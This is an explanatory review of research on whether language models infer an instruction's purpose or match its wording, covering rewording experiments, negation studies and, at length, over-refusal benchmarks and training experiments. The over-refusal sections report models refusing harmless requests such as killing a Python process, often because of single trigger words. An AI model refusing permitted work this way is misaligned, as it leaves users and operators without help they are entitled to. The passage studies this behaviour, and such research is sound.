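# Whether language models infer the purpose of instructions or match their wording: the evidence

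## The two explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies build shop assistants, maths tutors, travel desks and coding tools on these models, and steer them mostly with instructions written in ordinary language. Those instructions never cover everything customers ask, so the model extends them, well or badly, to cases their author did not write about. There are two competing explanations for how it does this. One is that the model infers what an instruction is for and applies it accordingly. The other is that it reacts to words and formats that resemble its training data.

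### System prompts and why they leave gaps

The operator is the company or developer who deploys a model. The system prompt is text, written in ordinary prose, that the operator places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a manual for developers who build on the company's Claude models, shows a complete one-sentence system prompt: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." AI companies also write system prompts for their own products. The Claude apps' system prompt, which appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), opens with facts about the company and its models in case a customer asks.

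The vocabulary varies a little. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, "system messages" come from OpenAI itself and operators write "developer messages"; both count as system prompts here. Where an operator's instruction conflicts with a user's request, OpenAI wants the operator's to win, within limits that OpenAI sets. (The examples below come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a revision in August 2026.)

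Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, even when the request still allows several reasonable readings. An operator who sets up a recipe assistant, for example, doesn't think to add that it shouldn't cover sport. In a similar example from OpenAI, the system prompt describes an agent for a recipe app and a user asks for the latest sports news. OpenAI wants the model to decline, because answering would go against the spirit of the operator's instructions. Anthropic gives a similar case with the opposite answer. The system prompt concerns customer service for one software product, the user asks a general coding question, and Claude can typically help, since the operator would probably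 want it to. The wording of the prompt doesn't settle either case, so the model has to infer what the operator wanted.

Unlike a new employee, who can ask a manager about a puzzling rule, the model usually can't ask the operator. Anthropic notes that the operator is often not following the conversation as it happens. The model therefore has to rely on the text and its own interpretation of it.

The purpose of a rule is the end its author wants it to serve, whether or not the rule states it. Its scope is the set of situations the author means it to cover. In Anthropic's example of uncertain scope, an operator writes "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and a user then writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers don't speak English, or may have wanted English regardless of the user's language. Anthropic suggests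 that Claude might reply formally in both English and French if the prompt contains no further clue.

The operator may also have made no decision for the model to infer. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of how AI tools handle what their users want, distinguishes "underexpressed" intent, where the person has a specific answer in mind but hasn't said it, from "indeterminate" intent, where the person has not yet formed a view. An operator who never thought about French speakers has indeterminate intent. The model can then only estimate what the operator would decide if asked, which is a different and less certain task than inferring a decision already made.

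### Templates, shortcuts and intentions

A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a person or program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI says it trained its models on inputs formatted as conversations, which are lists of messages labeled by source. So by the time an operator writes a system prompt, developers have already trained the model on many texts in a similar format, along with responses they approved.

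Such training mostly rewards the response. Several different internal processes could produce the same response, and they will generalize differently to requests outside the training.

Template matching means deciding how to apply an instruction from its resemblance in wording or format to instructions seen in training. Protect AI's *Ban Competitors Scanner*, a ready-made filter that operators can put in front of a model, is an extreme version. It checks the names of organisations in a customer's message against a list of competitors, and flags or alters the message if it finds a match. The filter has no information about why the operator drew up the list. A language model that matched templates would be far more flexible, since resemblance comes in degrees, but it would share the weakness that what a rule covers depends on wording and format.

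Intent inference, at the far end of the range, means extending an instruction by estimating what its author wanted and acting on that estimate. The term describes what the process does and leaves open whether it involves any conscious experience. Both OpenAI and Anthropic aim for something close to this. OpenAI wants its models to weigh the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, but never to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". These are targets, and OpenAI says in the same document that its production models don't yet fully meet its targets.

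A learned heuristic falls between the two explanations. It is a shortcut that is more abstract than a template and usually gives the intended result without representing the purpose. For example, a model might have learned to steer every conversation back to the operator's business. That habit isn't a template, because it would survive a change of wording and probably a change of language, but the model follows it without estimating why any particular rule exists.

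Without this middle category, every success on new wording would look like intent inference, and every odd failure would look like proof that the model had only ever matched words. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave in unintended ways when circumstances change. This may be the most awkward of the three possibilities for an operator, because a good shortcut passes the ordinary tests that a crude template would fail, then fails on an unusual request from a real customer.

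### Inferring a purpose, using one, acting on one

Talk of a model "understanding the point" of a rule runs together abilities that can come apart.

A model may have to infer an operator's unstated purpose. In Anthropic's example, an airline's system prompt includes "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." Out of context, the rule looks odd, even unhelpful. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. Anthropic wants Claude to reason the same way and tell a customer who asks that it can't discuss the weather.

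Using a stated purpose is easier, because the operator has done the guessing. Anthropic advises developers against writing just "NEVER use ellipses". It recommends adding that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't know how to pronounce them, and it assures developers that Claude will generalize from the explanation. If so, the model should also leave out a decorative row of asterisks, which the rule doesn't mention and the speech engine would handle just as badly. (The assurance is a vendor's advice to its customers, and deserves the weight one usually gives to that.)

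A model may infer or be told the purpose of an instruction without acting on it. For example, a model asked why a shop might forbid talk of competitors may well give a sensible answer, but when working as that shop's assistant, it may apply the rule in a way that conflicts with that answer. So a correct explanation of a rule doesn't show that the purpose guides the model's behaviour. A model that applies a rule clumsily may also still be able to state its purpose.

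In the airline case, the reply also doesn't show whether a model acted on the rule's purpose. Following the rule to the letter serves its likely purpose, so a model that inferred the purpose and a model that only matched the word "weather" would give the customer the same reply. Telling them apart would require a different question, perhaps from a customer who asks whether the evening flight will leave on time without mentioning the weather.

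### A shop assistant and four requests

In a constructed example, a shop deploys a model as its assistant with the rule "Do not discuss competitors' products" in the system prompt. The owner's purpose, which the prompt doesn't state, is to avoid sending customers elsewhere.

Suppose a shop tells its language model not to discuss competitors' products, to keep customers from buying elsewhere. If a customer asks how the shop's kettle compares with a rival's, an answer would violate both the rule's wording and its purpose. Telling a customer when an order will arrive violates neither. If a customer writes that a rival brand's charger is smoking and asks what to do, any useful reply discusses a competitor's product, so the wording forbids it, but telling the customer to cut the power wouldn't send them to another shop. If a customer looking at one of the shop's own kettles asks where else to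 buy it more cheaply, the wording allows an answer because no competitor's product comes up, but answering would directly defeat the rule's purpose.

| Request | Does the text forbid it? | Does the purpose forbid it? | Template matching predicts | Intent inference predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does your kettle compare with a rival's? | Yes | Yes | The model declines | The model declines |
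| When will my order arrive? | No | No | The model answers | The model answers |
| My rival-brand charger is smoking, what should I do? | Yes | No | The model declines | The model helps |
| Where else could I buy this more cheaply? | No | Yes | The model suggests other shops | The model declines |

The two explanations make the same prediction for the kettle comparison and the delivery question. A pure template matcher would get full marks on a test built only from requests like these, however long the test was. The predictions differ only for the smoking charger and the cheaper kettle, where the text of the instruction conflicts with its purpose. Refusing to help with the charger is over-extension, which means applying a rule to a case its author did not mean it to cover. Pointing the customer to a cheaper shop is under-extension, which means failing to apply a rule to a case its author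 meant it to cover.

The predictions of a learned heuristic depend on which heuristic the model has learned. OpenAI includes a similar example, in which the operator of "Acme store" tells the model not to bring up other stores and to steer customers back to Acme's products. A user asks to buy a competitor's product, and the approved reply declines and offers to describe similar Acme products. Suppose a model has learned from many such replies to talk about the shop's own range whenever rivals come up. It handles the kettle comparison, the delivery question and the cheaper kettle as the owner would want, but it responds to the customer with the smoking charger by promoting the shop's chargers. Declining to name a cheaper shop is therefore evidence against template matching, but does little to distinguish a reasonably good heuristic from intent inference. A better heuristic, such as declining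 only when the customer is shopping around, handles all four requests correctly, and behavioural tests in general have trouble distinguishing heuristics that good from intent inference.

Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information whenever there is a risk to human life, whatever the operator's instructions. A model with that default would help the customer with the smoking charger even if it ignored the purpose of the competitor rule. Helping is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred the rule's purpose, though a refusal would be fairly strong evidence that it didn't. A question about whether the shop's carrying case fits a rival's charger avoids this problem because no one is in danger. The rule's wording arguably forbids answering that too, but the owner would be glad of the sale.

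With the cheaper kettle, the model might decline because it doesn't have other shops' prices, or because anything playing a shop assistant tends to promote the shop. One can check by deleting the rule and asking again. If the reply stays the same, the rule didn't produce it. A strict reader could also say that a kettle on a rival's shelf is a competitor's product, in which case the rule's wording and purpose agree and the request can't distinguish the two explanations. Human readers would need to settle that before a real test. The model can serve the owner without pretending that other shops don't exist. Anthropic wants Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

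The most serious complication is that the example stipulates the owner's purpose. Another owner could have written the same rule for fear of lawsuits over false claims about rival goods. That owner would not mind the model naming a cheaper shop, but would want it to avoid giving advice about a rival's faulty charger. A model that inferred this purpose would name other shops and decline to discuss the charger. Template matching predicts the same replies, so they could also come from a model that inferred intent and made a reasonable but wrong guess. Writing the purpose into the system prompt and checking whether the replies change would address this problem, though it would test only whether the model uses a stated purpose, not how well it infers an unstated one.

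Researchers have four main kinds of evidence. Rewording experiments change an instruction's words or format but keep its purpose the same. Template matching predicts that behaviour will shift, and intent inference predicts that it mostly won't. Studies of scope test whether models apply instructions too broadly or too narrowly, including whether a single alarming word triggers a refusal. In studies of judgment, people and models decide whether someone has broken a rule when its text and purpose conflict. Studies of activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, look for signs of whether the model represents a rule's purpose or only its wording.

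## What happens when an instruction is reworded

A shop owner who writes "Leave competitors' products out of the conversation" wants the same thing as one who writes "Do not discuss competitors' products". Removing "not" from the second instruction reverses its meaning but leaves the rest of the wording intact. A model that matches wording is therefore prone to two failures. It may behave differently when only the wording changes, and it may behave the same way when the meaning changes.

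Most of the experiments use duller instructions than the shop's, such as word limits, because a program can check whether a response obeys them.

### Ten versions of one request

IFEval, a public test set from 2023, has 541 prompts. Each gives the model a task and one or more constraints, drawn from 25 types, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, answering only in lower case, or leaving out certain words. A short program checks only whether the response meets the constraints, for example by counting words or searching for commas, so a dull and inaccurate blog post passes if it is long enough. Strong models now do very well, and OpenAI's GPT-5 passes 95.9% of the prompts.

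Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether such scores hold up when the prompts vary slightly, as they would with real users. They had a language model write nine "cousin prompts" for each original. Three rephrase the original. Three add a compatible demand, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the marking program does not check. The other three change the constraint or the task, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", with the program's settings adjusted to match. A separate language model screened out faulty cousins. Its prompt included the marking programs' code, and in a trial it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

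Their measure gives a group of k prompts a single mark:

reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + passed(y₂) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise.

Here yⱼ is the model's response to the j-th prompt, and passed(yⱼ) is 1 if the program accepts that response and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is the average over all 541 groups. A model that passes nine of the ten prompts in a group gets the same score for that group as a model that passes none. With k = 1 the measure is ordinary accuracy.

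All 46 models scored lower on groups of ten prompts than on the original prompts. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, from 95.9% to 78.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

In a pilot experiment on length limits, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts that set a length and asked for every length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, each worded with "at least", "at most" and "around". Qwen3-8B's success on the resulting 10,944 prompts depended heavily on the exact number. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, although any answer that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one. This looks like a reaction to surface detail, but the model could equally be representing the request correctly and failing to control the length of its answers.

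### How far repetition alone lowers the score

A lower score when a model must pass every wording of an instruction is not, by itself, evidence of template matching, because the score can fall even if the model isn't sensitive to wording. If a model passes each of ten wordings 95% of the time, and its failures are independent of one another and of the wording, it will pass all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That is 35 points below its score on any single wording.

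Real failures aren't fully independent. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, passes 92.1% of the original prompts. If it passed the cousin prompts at the same rate and failed independently, it would pass all ten in 44% of groups. It passed all ten in 71.0% of groups because its failures tend to cluster on the same difficult tasks. The same calculation is close for GPT-5 on prompts that forbid certain words. Its accuracy there is 97.3%, which predicts 75% or 76% for all ten, and it scored 75.0%.

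Giving the model the same wording ten times provides a better baseline. Dong and colleagues did this for four models at temperature 1, where the model picks each fragment of text at random according to its estimated probabilities.

| Model | Passes the original prompt | Passes the same prompt ten times out of ten | Passes all ten cousin prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
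| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Repetition accounts for a good part of each fall, and about half or more for the three smaller models. Scores on the cousin prompts are still 12 to 18 points lower than on the repeated prompt.

That whole gap can't be attributed to wording, because six of the nine cousins change more than the wording. An extra formatting demand makes a prompt harder, and "around 450 words" is a different requirement from "at least 400". Dong and colleagues also score each type of cousin separately, in groups of four that include the original. Llama passed all four prompts in 88.9% of the rephrased groups, compared with 80.0% for added demands and 80.6% for altered constraints or tasks. Rephrasing therefore lowered its score by about three points, less than the drop from answering one identical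 prompt ten times. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the groups differ in size and the cousin scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. But it gives little reason to think that rewording alone makes this model less reliable. Qwen3-0.6B lost far more on rephrasing alone, falling from 58.0% to 41.4%, though there is no repeated-prompt figure for comparison.

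When two continuations are almost equally probable, any change to the prompt can change which one the model produces, including a change that nobody would think relevant. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. In such cases, rewording the prompt works much like sampling again, so a difference between two replies is not necessarily due to the meaning or style of the new wording.

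### When the marking is at fault

The test also needs paraphrases that ask for the same thing and marking that recognises a correct response however the model phrases it. Both need checking, because even established benchmarks can contain errors. One of IFEval's original prompts asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the program that marked responses required it fewer than six times. Dong and colleagues corrected this before testing.

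Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. Earlier work had found, for example, that labelling multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models. Such studies often use rigid answer matching, which might reject "car accident" because the key has "car crash". Others use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options without assessing a written reply. With either method, a change of format can distort the score even if the model would have given a good answer.

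Researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each. On one multiple-choice set, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The researchers then let the model answer freely and had another language model judge whether the answer matched the correct one. Accuracy was then about 90%, and its standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. For mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

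*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge model may also be sensitive to wording, and that researchers have to measure this before they rely on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose between responses to ten questions under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge preferred the same response under both sets for eight questions, and the other did so for seven. This is less of a concern for Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given a correct answer and agreed closely with human markers.

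The human marking is the most interesting part of their paper, and it supports them less than they suggest. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions overall, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as confirmation that templates hardly matter. It also means that for more than a quarter of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct, and on GPQA Diamond, one of the multiple-choice sets, the figure was nearly half. Average accuracy can stay flat while individual answers flip, because the flips cancel out. An operator's customers receive individual answers. (Some of those flips may be the near-ties described above, which again would need a repeated-prompt baseline to rule out.)

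### One word limit, many phrasings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, built a test that meets most of these objections. They wrote 100 short requests, each to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied nothing but the phrasing of the limit. Each model answered every version three times. Five people checked what the phrasings meant. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026, though GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. These are pooled results for eleven models:

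| Phrasing, where N is the required number | Answers of exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the plain phrasing ("Answer using exactly N words") scored 49.2%. Repeating that phrasing had moved its average by only 0.3 points, so chance doesn't plausibly explain a 30-point gap. Ambiguous wording doesn't either. All five human checkers read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as a demand for exactly N words, as they did the plain phrasing, yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower than with the plain phrasing.

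Negation doesn't explain the pattern. The double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain phrasing, while a positive sentence that puts the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7% across nine models. The effect also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain phrasing and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

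Compliance dropped similarly when the rule was to use a given keyword exactly once, from 77.4% with a positive phrasing to 44.3% with an "avoid" phrasing. The models mostly failed by omitting the keyword. With a looser limit of 8 to 12 words, the fall was smaller, from 89.4% to 80.6%. When the task was to produce data in JSON, a strict format, the "avoid" phrasing did best, at 20.6% against 13.1%. That last result is somewhat doubtful because nearly all the failures were outputs that the checking program could not parse, and a more lenient program might have passed some of them.

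Wording still has an effect after the controls. The effect is large for some phrasings, appears in recent models, and isn't just sampling noise or ambiguity that people would notice. It is less clear whether the models are matching templates. Template matching predicts better performance on familiar wording, and the plain phrasing is presumably far more common in training data than "Use no word count except N". But a model has to keep count while it writes, without drafting, and an awkward instruction might make that harder even if the model had represented the requirement correctly. The missing keywords look most like a reaction to single words, since a model that linked "avoid" with the keyword would leave it out. The tests also don't require a model to infer why someone gave an instruction. Someone who asks for exactly eight words may have a reason, such as a small box on a form, but the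 model can comply without working it out.

### When the meaning changes and the behaviour does not

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) is the classic evidence for the opposite failure. Webson and Pavlick asked models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. Some templates asked the proper question ("Are we justified in saying…?"), some asked a different one, such as whether the text was about sport, and others inserted an irrelevant remark about cooking or grammar.

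With a few training examples, models of up to 175 billion parameters learned about as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper ones. This is limited evidence that they don't understand instructions, because the examples themselves show what the task is. The results without examples are stronger evidence. T0++, a model trained on a large collection of instructions, scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper question. Every sentence in the set was grammatical, so a model judging grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. Webson and Pavlick caution that a model might understand an instruction but be unable to do the task, or might not comply with it, and that accuracy can't distinguish these cases from a lack of understanding. They do reject the idea that models ignored the templates entirely, because some kinds of template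 gave consistently worse results than others.

Their argument assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that it held for misleading instructions but not for irrelevant ones. When people were given two sentences and an irrelevant complaint about Middle English, they judged whether the second sentence followed from the first and scored 79%, much like the models. That is a sensible guess about what the questioner wants, so good performance with an irrelevant instruction is compatible with inferring intent and could even be called an example of it.

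People and models responded differently to misleading instructions. When people were asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, they answered that question, so they got every item wrong by the standard of the original task. T0++ kept doing the original task, as older models generally did when given misleading instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like the human participants overall, but inconsistently, and it also kept doing the original task when given the same-meaning question. Webson and colleagues could not say which part of GPT-4's training had made the difference, because OpenAI had published so little about it.

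Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) used a simpler reversal in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*. They took nine sets of questions and changed one word of the instruction, so that "Generate the correct answer" became "Generate the incorrect answer". Larger models did worse on the reversed instructions, and the average over original and reversed prompts stayed near 50% at every size. Both results would follow if the models ignored the changed word. With two options, a model that gets 80% right and ignores "incorrect" scores 80% on the original instruction and 20% on the reversed one, while a larger model that gets 90% on the original drops to 10%. The average is 50% in both cases. Models trained to follow instructions showed the same trend. The best method still scored 31.3 points below three 13-year-olds.

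The 2022 result is one of the clearest cases in the literature of models matching familiar wording, but the trend did not hold in general. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) found that performance on negated questions could follow a U-shape, getting worse as models grew and then recovering, and that the trend depended on model family, training and prompt style. The 2022 result now seems to describe certain models at a certain stage.

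Recent models clearly respond to prohibitions. GPT-5 could not have scored 97.3% on forbidden words if it treated "don't use this word" as "use this word". In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. With reasoning disabled, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 24.7% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention them, and in 72.2% when it did. The remaining failures differ in kind from those of 2022. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes comprehending a negative instruction from complying with it, and treats partial suppression of a banned word as a sign that the model has comprehended the ban. That seems right, but a list of banned words needs very little interpretation. It states exactly what it covers, so it is the easiest sort of rule for a template matcher to follow.

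## Refusals set off by single words

Developers also train models to decline requests that would help someone do harm, a rule much vaguer than a list of banned words. Nobody can write down everything the rule covers, but its purpose makes some cases easy to decide. A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program, and answering hurts no one. A model that declines has probably reacted to the word "kill".

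Over-refusal is a form of over-extension in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The over-extended rule comes from the developer's training, not the system prompt, but over-refusal still affects operators. For example, a camera shop's assistant might refuse to tell a customer where to shoot a good photo because of the word "shoot".

### How often models refuse harmless requests

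Researchers mostly measure over-refusal with two public test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest contains handwritten harmless questions that include alarming words, along with contrast prompts in which similar words carry a harmful meaning. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models commonly reject. Many studies use only its hard subset, about 1,300 prompts that seem toxic but are meant to be harmless. OR-Bench also includes toxic prompts that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

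The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the measured rate depends on how researchers detect refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), over-refusal rates on XSTest were usually lower when measured with a safety classifier than with a search for stock refusal phrases. The classifier looks for unsafe text, and a polite refusal to explain Python contains none, so the classifier can miss it.

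XSTest is now too easy for the leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models in August 2026 and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each refused 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 1.6% and GPT-5 mini 2.8%. Much higher rates come from older models. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, refused 56% of a different set of harmless requests.

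Current models still refuse prompts in newer, harder test sets. On FalseReject, Jordan's refusal rates ran from 15.2% to 45.2%. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of prompts, and a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 17.4%. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused 88.6% of those prompts. Some of these refusals may be defensible, because prompts that a program generates to look harmful aren't always clearly harmless.

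Models rarely refuse ordinary questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), ten models from late 2025 and early 2026 refused 82 of 29,140 prompts (0.28%). Refusal rates are far less predictable in biology, medicine and computer security. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 83% and 100% of biology research prompts labelled benign, depending on how the request was framed, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. The later Claude Opus 5 refused none of 1,490 attempts at laboratory-protocol tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026). The three GPT-5.6 models also refused none, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 failed to score on 258 questions from a medical benchmark, 215 of which three other models all answered correctly.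 Fable 5 came last of the four models wherever it refused often, but first on the questions it did answer.

The highest recent refusal rates may have little to do with how a model reads a request. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, refused 41.4% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to simulate environments in text. The items are not necessarily all harmless. Across four Claude models, 99.4% of refusals came with a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. *GlobeBench* classes these as refusals by the provider, so they probably resemble the classifier blocks in Jordan's figures. A customer may not notice the difference, but a block by an outside filter is not evidence of how the model itself extends rules.

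### How harmless wording becomes a cue

In the simplest form of safety training, each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal but doesn't mark which part of the request justifies refusing. Xue and colleagues describe a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The request is harmful because it is deceptive, but a model could do just as well on this example by learning to refuse after "create a video" or "Can you help me". They call such harmless phrases refusal triggers.

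Developers try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. The training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses, where a loss measures how far the model is from producing the wanted response:

L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model sees only refusals.

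To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten request, they repeated the extraction. They then produced three more versions, each less like the original, and gave them all to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that initially refused very little.

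| Version of the harmless request | Refused before safety training | Refused after training with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger as extracted | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Free to drop several details | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Xue and colleagues take the decline down the last column as evidence that resemblance to the harmful training requests causes the refusals, and they are probably right. In the second row, rewording the request while keeping its content made almost no difference. Refusals fell clearly only when the content changed. So the model had learned something closer to a heuristic, such as "refuse requests about getting documents out of an office filing cabinet", than to a template of memorised wording.

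They also looked for the triggers' influence inside a model, using a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals. For a harmless query q and a trigger t, they computed

similarity(q, t) = the average, over layers from the 15th onward, of cos(hₗ(q), hₗ(t))

Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l for the last token of the text, and the cosine is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction. The paper compares each query with its 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. Queries that the model refused were closer to the triggers than queries it answered. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had learned to refuse nearly all the triggers, and by the last token of a request its later layers may already reflect whether it will refuse. Two requests that the model is about to refuse could therefore have similar activations even if it refuses them for different reasons.

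If a model refuses requests about filing cabinets because it has seen them only with refusals, it needs to see harmless ones with answers. Xue and colleagues used 248 such examples built from the triggers, and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. After training with Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 57.2% of Koala, a set of ordinary user queries, and 99.1% of a set of database questions, which routinely use words that are alarming in other contexts, such as "drop", "inject" and "execute". With the 248 matched examples, it refused 21.1% and 5.4% respectively. It also refused somewhat fewer harmful requests than it did after training with Alpaca, though far more than before training.

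Most of the paper's results contradict its claim that the remedy brings refusals below their original level. The untrained model refused 5% of the Koala queries, compared with 21.1% after the remedy. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the figures were 16.8% and 59.2%. Training with Alpaca also made the model refuse 95.8% of grade-school maths problems. Those have hardly any content in common with harmful requests, so refusal triggers can't be the whole explanation. This kind of training seems to have made the model refuse almost anything unlike the examples it had seen answered.

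### Attaching a refusal to one word

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which changes only what follows a particular word in training. It divides a typical refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained several small models that had no prior instruction tuning on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the responses to the harmful requests.

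Models refused the most harmless prompts when trained on both statements and rationales. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after this training, and 71% after training on rationales alone. It declined nearly all directly harmful requests in both cases, though compliance on one of the two harmful test sets rose from 2% to 6% with rationales alone. The share of harmless prompts answered was 80% when the rationales named the requested act and 66% when they referred only to "such a request".

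Kim and Kim tested whether the stock refusal statement causes over-refusal because of its meaning or because it is always the same. When they opened every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, close to the 39% it answered with the actual refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements in place of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%. So a fixed opening makes a model more prone to over-refusal even when the opening isn't a refusal, as one would expect if the model were learning to produce a format in response to surface features of a request.

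The keyword experiment used the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". The researchers trained five versions of the model, one for each word, on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version's training data, only the responses to requests containing that version's word, about 51 of them, opened with the refusal statement. All other responses gave just the rationale. The researchers then asked each version 50 harmless questions per word. For each word, the third column below averages the results from the four versions trained with the refusal statement paired with a different word.

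| Word in the harmless question | Answered, no refusal statements in training | Answered, statement attached to another word | Answered, statement attached to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

For every word, the version that had learned to open with a refusal after that word answered the fewest questions. The average gap between the last two columns is 11 points. The learned association between the word and the refusal opening explains this pattern. Differences in how well the versions had learned about harm can't easily explain it, because all five were trained on the same harmful requests with the same explanations of why they were harmful.

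The individual figures are shaky because 50 questions is a small sample. The fall for "kill" from the second column to the last amounts to three questions. "Money" shows the largest fall between those columns, but most of that fall appears whichever word the statement is paired with, so only about 6 points are specific to "money". The experiment also can't fully separate a word from its topic, since a harmless question containing "drug" may well be about drugs. The result for "shoot" is more convincing if the harmless questions were about photography, because they would then share little with the training requests apart from the word.

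### Scoring words by their effect on refusal

Kim and Kim created an association in order to study it. Zhang and colleagues looked for associations already present in eight open models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. They began by appending a harm-related word to each of 96 prompts and, in a separate run, a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden" in place of "bomb". For prompt p and word pair w they recorded

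D(p, w) = h(p + harm word) − h(p + neutral word)

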